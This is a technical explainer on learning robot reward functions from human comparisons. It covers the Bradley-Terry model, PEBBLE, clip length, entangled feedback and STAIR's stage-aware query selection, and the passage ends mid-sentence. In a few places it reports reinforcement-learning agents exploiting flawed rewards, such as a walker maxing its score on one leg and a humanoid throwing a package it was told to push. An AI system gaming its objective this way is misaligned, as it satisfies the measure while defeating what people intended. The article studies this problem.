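# Learning from human preferences for multi-stage robot manipulation tasks

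## How does a robot learn from human comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot or other learning system on judgements about which of two behaviours is better. A person watches two short recordings of the robot and picks the one they prefer. A computer fits a scoring function to many such choices, and the robot then practises until its behaviour scores well. This is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate or write down as a formula. Much of the research concerns manipulation, in which a robot moves objects by touching them. Many manipulation tasks consist of steps that depend on one another.

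Take a robot arm that has to wipe a stain off a table. It must reach a sponge, grasp it, then push it across the stain. Many times a second the arm's controller receives the *state*, a description of the scene such as the positions of the gripper and the sponge, and sends out an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. The full record of states and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

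R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps later adds only about 0.37 to the current return. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected return. The reward alone therefore defines the task, and training will favour any behaviour that collects a lot of reward, including behaviour nobody wanted.

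### Tasks whose steps depend on one another

The sponge task is *multi-stage*, meaning that it has parts with their own sub-goals, and a later part has no effect until an earlier one has succeeded. For example, if the gripper isn't holding the sponge, even a good sweep over the stain cleans nothing.

*STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) represents a multi-stage task as a chain of stages, ω₁ → ω₂ → … → ω_N. Each stage is a group of states, and a function gives the probability that a state belongs to a given stage. Along a trajectory, the stage number starts at one and can only stay the same or rise by one, so an attempt that fails halfway contains only the early stages. This is a simplification because the chain can't represent a return to an earlier stage, such as when an arm drops the sponge and has to reach for it again.

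A later stage can also depend on how well an earlier one was done. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another, and pointed out that stacking depends critically on having picked up the brick in a sensible way. Similarly, a robot may succeed in grasping a sponge by one corner, but the push may then fail because of that grasp.

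Most experiments in this field use Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing a puck on a shelf (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019). The task closest to the sponge example is "push with stick", in which the arm must grasp a stick and use it to push another object to a target.

Luan and colleagues argue that most Meta-World tasks are multi-stage. Opening a window, for instance, requires grasping the handle and then pulling it. To support this claim, they trained a classifier to predict the time step of a single state from an expert's trajectory, and it was right 81% of the time. This shows that early and late states look different, but not that the late steps depend on the early ones, since a classifier could also predict the time step from the arm's position during one smooth reach. The task descriptions are better evidence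 of dependence.

### Why the reward is hard to write

The simplest reward for the sponge task is a terminal reward of 1 if the sponge has crossed the stain and 0 otherwise. But a policy that starts from random movement will almost never reach, grasp and push in the right order by luck. Nearly every attempt receives zero, so the robot can't learn from the rewards what to change. Popov and colleagues used a success-only reward by default in the Lego experiments. To learn the full task from scratch, they combined a more data-efficient algorithm with extra rewards for intermediate stages, and needed just under 10 million steps of experience, or less than ten hours on 16 robots.

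The usual alternative is a hand-written staged reward, which gives points for progress along the way. In Meta-World's stick task, for example, the arm can earn at most 1 point per step before it has the stick, for closing the gripper around it. Once the gripper is within 0.02 length units of the stick and the stick has risen by more than 0.01, the reward jumps to at least 2, then climbs as the stick and the pushed object approach the target. It reaches 10 when the object arrives. A sponge version would need the same kind of thresholds and weights. If holding the sponge earns nearly as many points as pushing it, the arm may learn to hold it and stay put.

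Experts find it difficult to write a reward function even in simulation, where the program knows the exact position of every object. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's rewards were designed. The first version began as a six-step recipe for one task: move above the object, descend, close the gripper, rise clear of any walls, move above the goal, descend again. For other tasks, the designers deleted the steps that were not needed. On some tasks, optimising the resulting reward never produced a policy with a high success rate.

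The second version has 50 mostly separate reward functions. The designers wanted each one to be learnable within 20 million steps, to put few constraints on how the arm moves, and to have a similar scale across tasks. They found it difficult to meet all three aims at once, and settled for roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Rewards peak at around 1,200 per step on pick-and-place in the old version and at 10 in the new one. The learning algorithm PaCo averaged 26% success on a ten-task set with the old rewards and 74% with the new ones, so Meta-World scores from different papers are comparable only when the papers used the same version.

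A physical robot also has no direct access to the positions of objects. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists the instruments that earlier projects installed just to compute a reward, including accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

Even when a policy maximises its reward, the reward may describe the wrong behaviour. In the same study, a simulated two-legged walker earned the maximum score from its benchmark's reward while walking on one leg. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe reward design in practice as a cycle in which the designer picks a reward, eventually meets a situation where it encourages the wrong behaviour, revises it, and starts again. The cycle gets slower as the designer adds requirements. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a search over 343 hand-engineered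 rewards for a task with three behavioural requirements, and none produced a policy that both met the requirements and solved the task.

This case for learned rewards is weaker than it was a few years ago, because language models have become good at writing reward code. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tests two systems in which a model drafts a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the draft. On 12 simulated tabletop tasks, both systems beat the human-written rewards, and the newer one reached a success rate of 0.90. The older system, Eureka, revises its drafts using only numerical statistics. On a harder task, it trained a simulated humanoid to deliver a package by throwing it, although the instruction was to push it gently. The newer system also uses video of the result, and it corrected this error. Both systems still need a simulator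 that gives the code access to the state of the scene, and an instruction that states clearly what the person wants. Where either is missing, asking people to compare behaviours remains attractive.

A person compares two clips, one in which the gripper grazes the sponge and one in which it closes around the sponge, and picks the second. After enough such choices, the learned reward function gives higher scores to states in which the gripper holds the sponge, so nobody has to write a threshold for a good grip. The reward is only as good as the judgments behind it, and Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that a single overall judgment is often ambiguous on long tasks.

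### The learning loop

Training alternates between gathering verdicts and improving the policy. In the form that later work treats as standard, one round goes as follows.

1. The arm attempts the task with its current policy, and the computer stores every step in a memory called the *replay buffer*.
2. The program cuts short clips, or *segments*, out of the stored trajectories.
3. The program shows a person two segments side by side. This pair is a *query*. The person prefers one, calls them equal, or says that the two do not compare, in which case the program discards the pair.
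4. Supervised learning fits the *reward model*, a neural network that scores each step, to all the verdicts so far.
5. The program goes back through the replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new model's score.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the return under those scores.

The arm then tries again, and the next round of queries uses clips of its new attempts. Repeating this is essential because in the first rounds the sponge arm only waves about and occasionally touches something, so the clips contain no pushing for anyone to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when all the queries come from the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and the resulting policies behaved strangely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing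 points but not to score, so they played endless identical rallies.

The program also has to choose which pairs to show a person. A common method trains several reward models on the same human judgments and picks the pairs on which they disagree most. Christiano and colleagues found that this method worsened performance on some tasks, while the *PEBBLE* experiments showed a benefit mainly on harder tasks.

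### From verdicts to a reward model

Step 4 needs a rule that connects a verdict about two whole clips to scores for single steps. Nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Let R(A) be the total of the reward model's scores over clip A, and R(B) the total over clip B. The model assumes that

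P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])), the logistic function of the difference between the totals. Suppose clip A shows the gripper closing on the sponge and has a total of 3.0, while clip B shows it brushing past and has a total of 2.0. With a difference of 1.0, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 2.0 gives 88%. Chess rating systems use the difference between two players' ratings in much the same way to predict how often the stronger player wins.

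The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total scores, so adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the prediction when the clips are the same length. Human comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues set it by normalizing the scores to an average of zero.

Fitting means choosing the network's weights to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the *cross-entropy loss*, summed over all queries:

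Loss = −Σ [ y · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

Here y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 if they called the clips equal. In the sponge example, choosing A adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss, and choosing B adds −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to each clip's total has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the other answer. Training therefore widens the gap between the totals if the person chose A, with a gradient of 0.27, and narrows it if they chose B, with a gradient of 0.73. The reward model changes more when the person gives an answer it had rated as less likely.

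People sometimes press the wrong button, but the plain formula assigns almost no probability to a mistake when two clips are very unequal. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%.

### The 2017 method and PEBBLE

Before 2017, researchers had trained agents on human comparisons only for small problems or with hand-coded task features. Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, were the first to make the idea work at the scale of modern deep learning. Their labellers compared clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 human comparisons per task, policies on eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

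The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers did the labelling on two of the eight tasks. None of the tasks involved grasping. A more striking result may be that a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour, even though no reward function existed for that behaviour.

The main weakness of the 2017 method was that it wasted experience. Because the reward model keeps changing during training, the method used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and then discard it. PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues published in 2021, uses an *off-policy* algorithm called soft actor-critic, which learns from old experience repeatedly. The rewards stored with old experience go out of date, so PEBBLE relabels that experience in step 5 of the loop.

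PEBBLE also adds an exploration phase before the first query, in which the policy earns reward only for reaching states far from those already in the buffer. The first clips a person sees then show varied behaviour rather than random twitching. In tests on a four-legged walking robot, relabelling improved performance substantially, and the exploration phase improved it further.

To measure this quickly, the researchers mostly replaced people with a *scripted teacher*, a program that adds up the benchmark's reward over each clip and always prefers the clip with the larger sum. It is far more consistent than a person. On six Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward and outperformed an updated version of the 2017 method on every task. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), an overlapping team, also found PEBBLE ahead in most environments in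 their *B-Pref* benchmark, with large gains on manipulation. PEBBLE has since been the standard baseline.

The number of queries behind those results varied widely. Clips on Meta-World lasted ten time steps, out of 500 in an attempt. Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button each took at most 10,000 queries, while opening a drawer and sweeping a puck into a hole had budgets of 25,000 and 50,000. The 2017 labellers needed three to five seconds per query, and at that rate 50,000 queries would take one person 42 to 69 hours, for one task in one simulated setting. The number of stages does not fully explain the difference, since opening a door also means getting hold of a handle before pulling, and it needed far fewer queries.

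## Why does one comparison say so little about a task with several steps?

PEBBLE's budget of 50,000 queries for sweeping a puck into a hole suggests that a reward model learns very little from each comparison. One reason is that the feedback is *sparse*, meaning it gives very little information per attempt, such as one judgement for hundreds of steps. Feedback can also be *entangled*, when one judgement combines opinions of several stages or qualities, such as the grasp and the push. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes up for sparse feedback but doesn't necessarily untangle it. A robot that rarely completes the early steps also produces few clips of the later ones for people to compare.

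### One bit for hundreds of steps

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and less when the answer is predictable. If the reward model already gives one answer a 73% chance, the choice carries at most 0.84 bits on average, and at 99% it carries at most 0.08. Yet the reward model has to score every step, and two full Meta-World attempts contain 1,000 steps between them.

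Suppose a person prefers an attempt in which the arm grasps the sponge and wipes the stain to one in which it does neither. A reward could fit this preference by giving 2 points for the grasp, giving 2 points for the wipe, or spreading 2 points over every step of the better attempt, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only each attempt's total score. As Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS*, policy training then relies on the scores of single steps, which the comparisons don't determine. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted a standard reward model's scores on a box-closing task and found that they barely changed within each clip.

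Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out how the cost of learning grows with the amount of behaviour behind each verdict. In their model, an attempt has H steps, cut into m equal segments, and a labeller gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The chance of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. The cost is the return that the learner loses during training, compared with following the best policy from the start. Their upper limit on this cost contains the factor

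exp(H · r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the factor is about 3.5 for 20 segments, and about 70 billion for a single verdict on the whole attempt.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens at large totals. A segment worth 10 points gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time and a segment worth 12 points gets one 99.999% of the time, so the answers hardly distinguish them. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. In a simulation with nine states and 30,000 attempts, performance worsened steeply as they went from 20 segments to one. When the labeller instead reported each segment's total reward as a number, segment length made almost no difference. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from allowing only two possible answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback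 under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended both results to problems with too many states to list.

These results only partly apply to comparisons. A comparison depends on the difference between two totals, and that difference can be small for two long clips of similar quality, which keeps the comparison in the steep part of the curve. Both papers also measure only the effect of length and don't vary the number of stages that depend on one another, so they give no direct estimate of how many more queries a five-stage task needs than a two-stage one.

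### How long should a clip be?

Short clips narrow down what a person is judging, since one second of movement can include only a few steps. If a clip shows only the gripper closing on the sponge, there is little doubt about what the person judged. But the clip ends before anyone can see whether the grasp holds during the push.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The usual preference model adds up the reward inside each clip, so it predicts that people will prefer the first, where the car hasn't lost any reward yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proposed a model based on how far the decisions in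 a clip fall short of the best possible decisions, and it predicted real people's choices better in a simple grid world.

Showing whole attempts avoids this problem, but each judgment then covers every step. Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, chose whole attempts because people can't judge a robot's service until it is finished. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses whole attempts, and tentatively attributes some of the noise in its results to the difficulty of working out which steps led to a judgment.

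Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, labellers spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per query grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and they chose the shortest clips in that range. This is a sensible way to save labelling time, but it doesn't ensure that a clip is long enough to show the consequences of a grasp. Short clips may also have been too confusing in the video game Qbert, which could explain why the agent trained on human feedback never beat the first level.

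Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put the trade-off into a formula. Their method trains a policy directly from comparisons of clips, without a reward model. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good the policy is stays below

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

Here L is the length of a clip, N is the total number of steps the labeller watches, and ν is the labeller's largest error in guessing what happens after a clip ends. The first term grows with L because the same amount of footage yields fewer long clips. The second term shrinks because a longer clip leaves less to guess. With γ = 0.99, lengthening clips from 10 steps to 50 makes the first term 2.2 times as large and cuts the second from 0.91ν to 0.61ν.

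A larger N shrinks only the first term, so the best clip length should rise with the labelling budget. Assmus and colleagues found this when they trained a simulated running robot with clips of 5 to 40 steps. They also compared their method with three that use whole attempts. Each clip length got as much footage as two of those methods received. As attempts got longer, the whole-attempt methods mostly did worse, while the clip method held steady or improved. However, the labels carried more information than any person's would. The program collected 50 simulated answers for each pair and scored each clip partly by the reward the robot earned after the clip ended, which a person watching the clip can't see.

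In the *PAWS* experiments, Taranovic and colleagues trained policies on the learned scores of single steps, using automatic labels on ten Meta-World manipulation tasks. Success fell sharply as they lengthened the clips from one step to about 16, and it stayed low for longer clips. Longer clips also came with fewer comparisons, because the researchers kept the total footage roughly constant (20,000 pairs at 32 steps, for example, but 10,000 at 64). This is probably not the main cause of the drop, since a second version that used the same labels but weighted whole clips instead of single steps was much more stable. One-step clips did well here only because the labels came from an expert policy that could rate a single action, whereas a person couldn't judge a grasp from one step.

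Liu and colleagues let the learner cut each attempt anywhere, and their theoretical guarantee was strongest when the segments were equal in length. But their analysis assumes that the labeller responds only to the total reward in a segment, so it leaves out how easy each segment is to judge. A real person may well find a complete grasp easier to judge than the end of a reach followed by half a grasp, which would be a reason to cut clips at the boundaries between stages.

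### One verdict about two qualities

Give each attempt at the sponge task a grasp quality g and a push quality p, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the two:

R = w_g · g + w_p · p

Attempt A has a perfect grasp and a weak push (g = 1, p = 0.4). Attempt B has a poor grasp and a perfect push (g = 0.3, p = 1). If the person prefers B, and the answer reflects the reward without error, then

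0.3·w_g + w_p > w_g + 0.4·w_p

which simplifies to 0.6·w_p > 0.7·w_g. The verdict shows that 0.6 times the push weight exceeds 0.7 times the grasp weight, and nothing more. A grasp weight of 0.5 and a push weight of 1 satisfy this. So do weights of −1 and 1, which penalise the robot for grasping well.

Training may even produce a penalty for good grasps. If both weights start at zero, the first gradient step changes them in proportion to the differences between the attempts, −0.7 for the grasp and +0.6 for the push, so the grasp weight drops below zero even if the person values a good grasp. Asking a hundred people about the same pair would better estimate how strongly people prefer B, but gradient descent on their answers would still end with a negative grasp weight.

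A comparison in which only the grasp differs rules this out. Suppose attempt C has the same poor grasp as B and the same weak push as A (g = 0.3, p = 0.4). If the person prefers A to C, then 0.7·w_g > 0, so the grasp weight must be positive. Together, the two comparisons place the grasp weight between 0 and about 0.86 times the push weight. With k qualities, at least k comparisons are needed to establish that all k weights are positive.

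People sometimes answer wrongly, which brings back the problem of sparse feedback. With weights of 0.5 and 1, the totals for A and C differ by only 0.35, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will prefer A 59% of the time. It would take about 90 answers for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right.

Pairs like A and C may also be hard to find when one step depends on another, because a poor grasp usually leads to a poor push. If grasp and push quality always rise and fall together, no set of comparisons can separate their weights. Qualities of the whole attempt raise the same difficulty. Torne and colleagues give the example of one attempt that is faster and another that is safer, where an overall preference doesn't reveal which quality decided it. Short clips can add another ambiguity if one shows the arm reaching and the other shows it pushing.

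### Why late steps are missing from the data

Suppose 5% of attempts include a successful grasp, and the program picks pairs of whole attempts at random. Both attempts include a grasp with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so only about 2.5 pairs in 1,000 compare the pushing in one attempt with the pushing in another. If half of all attempts include a successful grasp, about 250 pairs in 1,000 do.

| Attempts that achieve a grasp | Pairs per 1,000 with no grasp | Pairs with one grasp | Pairs with two grasps |
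|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 902.5 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 640 | 320 | 40 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 250 |

Pairs in which only one attempt includes a grasp can show that grasping is better than not grasping, but not which way of pushing is better. Collecting 100 comparisons of pushing would take about 40,000 random pairs at a 5% grasp rate and 400 at a 50% rate, because both attempts must reach the push. Short clips make these comparisons even rarer. If pushing takes up a fifth of each attempt that reaches it, then at the 5% rate a random clip shows pushing 1% of the time, and only one pair in 10,000 compares two pushes. If the robot passes each stage half the time, every additional stage divides the share of useful pairs by four.

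This problem can reinforce itself. A reward model trained on almost no examples of pushing can't score it reliably. A policy trained on those scores is then not reliably rewarded for pushing, or for holding the sponge in a way that makes pushing possible. As a result, the next batch of clips also contains almost no pushing, and the reward model's scores for it don't improve.

The timing of the queries matters as well. Christiano and colleagues asked most of their questions early, and the rate fell by about half each time the length of training doubled. This gives the policy a decent reward from the start, which matters for a walking robot. But if a sponge arm doesn't grasp reliably until late in training, many of the queries will already have been used on reaching. Torne and colleagues are more optimistic, and suggest that repeated rounds of feedback can form a natural curriculum, with early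 preferences about the first stages and later preferences about the last ones. That works only if the robot reaches the last stages while people are still answering questions.

Liu and Chen tried to break the circle with a rough hand-written reward that guides the robot to the basic task. Its weight falls steadily to zero over training, so the learned preferences gradually replace it. They tested this with simulated preferences on one simulated task, in which a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and it improved both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Someone still has to write part of the reward, but a rough version for "move the gripper towards the sponge" is much easier to write than a full staged reward.

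### When comparisons carry more than success labels

The main alternative to comparisons is to label each attempt as a success or a failure, which can be even less informative on a hard task. A long manipulation attempt can span hundreds of steps and several phases, with success or failure visible only at the end (*PACE*, 2026). A success label carries 0.29 bits on average if 5% of attempts succeed, and 0.08 bits if 1% do. A comparison between two failures can still carry up to one bit, for instance when one gripper closes next to the sponge and the other waves in the air. So the 902.5 pairs without a grasp can help the robot learn to grasp, even though they are useless for learning to push.

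Christiano and colleagues saw this effect in Enduro, a racing game where the player must overtake other cars. Agents trained on the game's score, or on scripted labels based on it, struggled because random driving rarely overtakes anyone. Human labellers tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed the one trained on the score. The human result comes from a single run, and a different learning algorithm did about as well using the score alone.

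The advantage depends on the labeller noticing partial progress. A scripted teacher that rewards only success rates two failures as equal, so it can't reproduce what the human labellers did in Enduro. A staged reward such as Meta-World's lets it credit partial progress, but someone must first work out how to write that reward.

### When the order of steps needs memory

So far, the reward model has scored each step from the current state and action. This is enough for "grasp the sponge, then push it", because the state shows whether the gripper is holding the sponge. The model can reward movement across the stain only while the gripper holds the sponge, so a policy that tries to push first will earn nothing.

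Now suppose the arm has to dip the sponge in cleaning fluid before wiping. If the state contains only positions, a wet sponge above the stain looks the same as a dry one, so the reward model has to give both the same score, however many comparisons it is trained on. If two attempts contain the same states and actions, but one dips before wiping and the other wipes before dipping, their total scores are equal. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts a 50% preference for each, even if every person prefers the first.

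*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a robot has to collect coffee before turning on the TV. If the robot gets its reward only for completing the whole task, no reward that depends only on the latest step can express this. The solution is to keep a record of which subtasks are complete. In the sponge task, adding one entry to the state for whether the arm has dipped the sponge would make the order visible again. Reward machines also track completed stages explicitly.

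The reward model can also learn what information to keep from earlier in an attempt. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) adds hidden information that builds up during the attempt, and gives preferences about the order of behaviours as one reason for doing so. Torne and colleagues score each moment using everything the robot has observed so far. Christiano and colleagues used the last four observations in their Atari experiments, which is enough to show which way a ball is moving but not what happened a minute earlier.

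Memory of this kind helps only if the clip includes the earlier step. If a two-second clip begins after the arm has dipped the sponge, the person may be unable to see that the sponge is wet, and a reward model whose input starts at the same point has no record of the dip. People need to see both steps to judge their order, which may require much longer clips than judging either step alone.

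## What happens when the two clips show different stages?

Two short clips may still show different parts of the task. Suppose one clip shows the arm reaching smoothly for the sponge, and the other shows it pushing the sponge along a crooked line. The person has to weigh a good reach against a poor push, and we learn little from their choice about how to do either.

Luan and colleagues call this problem *stage misalignment*. Their method, STAIR, presented at NeurIPS 2025, favours pairs of clips from the same stage without anyone having to define the stages. The theory behind STAIR is less convincing than its result on a simulated door-opening task, where a robot arm trained with it opened doors more reliably after 5,000 labels than one trained with PEBBLE did after 10,000.

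### Do people prefer later stages?

Clips from different stages could cause two opposite problems. People might find them hard to compare. Luan and colleagues cite event segmentation theory, a psychological account of how people divide continuous action into separate events, and suggest that comparing across such a division takes more mental effort, though they did not measure effort. Or the comparison might be too easy, because people simply choose the clip that shows the later stage, whatever its quality, a tendency called *stage reward bias*.

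To describe it, Luan and colleagues split the reward for a state *s* and action *a* into two parts:

r(s, a) = r_stage(s) + r_sa(s, a)

The first part is the average reward of the stage the state belongs to. The second is how much better or worse the action is than the average for that stage.

Suppose a typical reaching clip has a total reward of 1, a typical pushing clip has a total of 4, and good or poor execution adds or subtracts 0.5. A smooth reach then totals 1.5 and a crooked push 3.5, so under the Bradley-Terry model a person prefers the crooked push 88% of the time. If the reach is poor and the push is clean, the person prefers the push 98% of the time. Because the person usually chooses the push in both cases, the answer gives little information about quality. When both clips show pushing, the reward for the stage cancels out. The person then prefers the clean push to the crooked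 one 73% of the time, and this preference depends only on how well the arm pushed.

To check whether people have this bias, Luan and colleagues cut one-second clips from the attempts of well-trained policies, paired them at random, and themselves judged which clip was more useful for achieving the task. They gave 20 answers per task and mostly preferred the clip that started later.

This evidence is weak, partly because the numbers are small. All the clips came from expert policies, so their quality varied little, and the experiment couldn't show whether people would choose a poor late clip over a good early one. The instructions also described the finished result, such as a window sliding to a clearly open position, which may have encouraged people to prefer clips near the end. People might also prefer a later clip for reasons other than its stage. For example, they might be judging regret,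 which is how far the robot's decisions fall short of the best ones.

Calling the preference a "bias" can also be misleading. A robot pushing the sponge has got further than one still reaching for it, so the person is right to prefer the push. But the robot learns no more from a thousand comparisons between these two stages than from a few.

### How many comparisons does misalignment waste?

Luan and colleagues estimate the waste in a simplified model in which each stage is a single state with a fixed number of possible actions. The robot passes through the stages in order, and each query compares two actions, each taken in a particular stage.

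With four stages and five actions in each, there are 20 options and 190 possible pairs. Only 40 of those pairs, or 21%, compare two actions in the same stage. If the stage reward bias is so strong that the stage alone decides every comparison between stages, the other 150 pairs show only how the person ranks the four stages, and five well-chosen comparisons are enough to find that ranking. A program that picks pairs at random then needs about 4.75 times as many queries to collect the same number of useful comparisons as one that picks only pairs from the same stage.

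If a task has Ω stages, only about 1/Ω of randomly selected pairs show the same stage, so the waste grows with the number of stages. With Υ actions in each stage, ranking the actions within every stage takes on the order of Ω·Υ·log Υ same-stage comparisons. Random selection needs on the order of Ω²·Υ·log Υ comparisons in total to get that many. Doubling the number of stages therefore doubles the number of same-stage comparisons needed but quadruples the total. This argument is sound if the bias is assumed to be very strong.

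Luan and colleagues also claim that random selection needs many more queries when there is no strong bias, but their proof has a gap. They treat learning as a sorting problem. Sorting n items takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, because there are n! possible orders and each answer may rule out no more than half of those remaining. Ranking five actions in each of four stages therefore takes at least 4 × log₂(5!), or about 28 comparisons.

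For random selection, the proof starts from the 20! possible orders of all 20 options and counts only 4! = 24 of them as acceptable. This gives log₂(20!/24), or about 56 comparisons, twice as many as before.

But far more than 24 orders are acceptable. The 24 are those in which all five actions of one stage come first, then all five of another, and so on. The robot only needs the right ranking within each stage, and it doesn't matter how the options of different stages are interleaved. The number of orders that keep every stage's own ranking correct is

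(ΩΥ)! / (Υ!)^Ω

which is about 11.7 billion in this example. With this number in place of 24, the result is again about 28 comparisons, exactly the same as for same-stage selection. The two figures are equal for any number of stages and actions, so the counting argument shows no extra cost at all.

Mismatched pairs may still be less useful in practice. Comparisons between stages can show only indirectly which of two actions in the same stage a person prefers, for instance when they prefer grasp A to a push and that push to grasp B. The proof doesn't establish how much less useful this makes them. It is also about a harder task than the robot's, which is only to find the best action in each stage. Finding the best of five actions takes four comparisons, so all four stages take 16.

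A simulation supports the argument for strong bias. It had 100 stages with five actions each, and the learner received 200 comparisons in each of 100 rounds. Under random selection, about one pair in a hundred came from the same stage, so only about 200 of the 20,000 comparisons gave direct information about which action to choose. The learner found a good policy more efficiently with same-stage selection.

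A separate difficulty is showing that real tasks have stages in this sense. Luan and colleagues measure how well a task divides into stages by the average probability that a state belongs to the stage assigned to it. They prove that this measure is at least the square of their time-step classifier's accuracy, so an accuracy of 81% guarantees a value of at least 0.66. But a task with a single stage scores 1, because every state certainly belongs to that stage, so a high value is no evidence that a task has several stages.

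### What same-stage comparisons leave out

In the simplified model, the robot moves on to the next stage whatever it does. A real arm can fail to grasp the sponge, or hover over it for the whole attempt, so its reward has to make the next stage worth reaching. Same-stage comparisons alone can't ensure this.

Suppose the person's own scores per step are 0 for waving the arm about, 1 for closing in on the sponge, 2 for a crooked push and 3 for a clean one. Same-stage comparisons determine the difference between the two reaching scores and the difference between the two pushing scores, but not the difference between reaching and pushing. A reward model could lower both pushing scores by 3, to −1 and 0, and still predict every same-stage comparison equally well. The arm would then earn 1 per step by staying close to the sponge without grasping it, and at most 0 by pushing. A comparison in which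 a person prefers pushing to reaching would count against this reward.

Comparisons between stages are useful for teaching the robot to move on to the next stage, but the simplified model is built so that they teach it nothing. The model therefore makes random selection look worse than it would be on a real task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) surveys automatic progress models, some of which identify the current stage in a sequence and score progress within it.

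A sensible plan would be to ask a few questions that establish the order of the stages and use the rest to compare clips from the same stage. STAIR probably comes close to this, though not deliberately, because it lowers the priority of mismatched pairs without excluding them. Some clips also cross from one stage into the next. If one two-second clip shows the arm reaching and then grasping, and another shows it only reaching, a person who prefers the first gives the reward model evidence that grasping is worth more.

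### How STAIR measures the gap between stages

Two clips from the same time in different attempts can show different stages, because the robot gets faster as it learns. The arm may still be reaching at step 60 of an early attempt but already pushing at step 60 of a later one, and the replay buffer contains both attempts. Matching stages by time, the simplest method, therefore works for a fixed policy but is unreliable while the policy is changing.

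STAIR instead estimates how long the current policy would take to get from one state to another. It uses the *successor distance*, which Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, developed for robots that have to reach a chosen goal:

d(x, y) = log [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ]

Here p(y | x) is the discounted probability that a robot starting in state x is later in state y. Being in y after k steps has weight γᵏ, so earlier arrivals count more. The numerator is the same quantity for a robot that starts in y, so the distance from any state to itself is zero.

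The formula is easiest to understand when the robot is certain to reach y after H steps and can then stay there. In that case

d(x, y) = H · log(1/γ)

so the distance is proportional to the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.1 for ten steps and 1.0 for a hundred. When outcomes are uncertain, a state that the robot rarely reaches is far away even if a lucky attempt gets there quickly. Myers and colleagues proved that the distance still obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y. Their main definition uses the best policy for each pair of states. STAIR uses the robot's current policy, so the distances change as the robot learns.

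A neural network learns these distances from recorded attempts by *contrastive training*. The program draws a batch of state pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), in which yᵢ comes later in the same attempt as xᵢ. It then adjusts a matching score f so that each xᵢ scores higher with its own yᵢ than with the states drawn from other attempts. In other words, it raises

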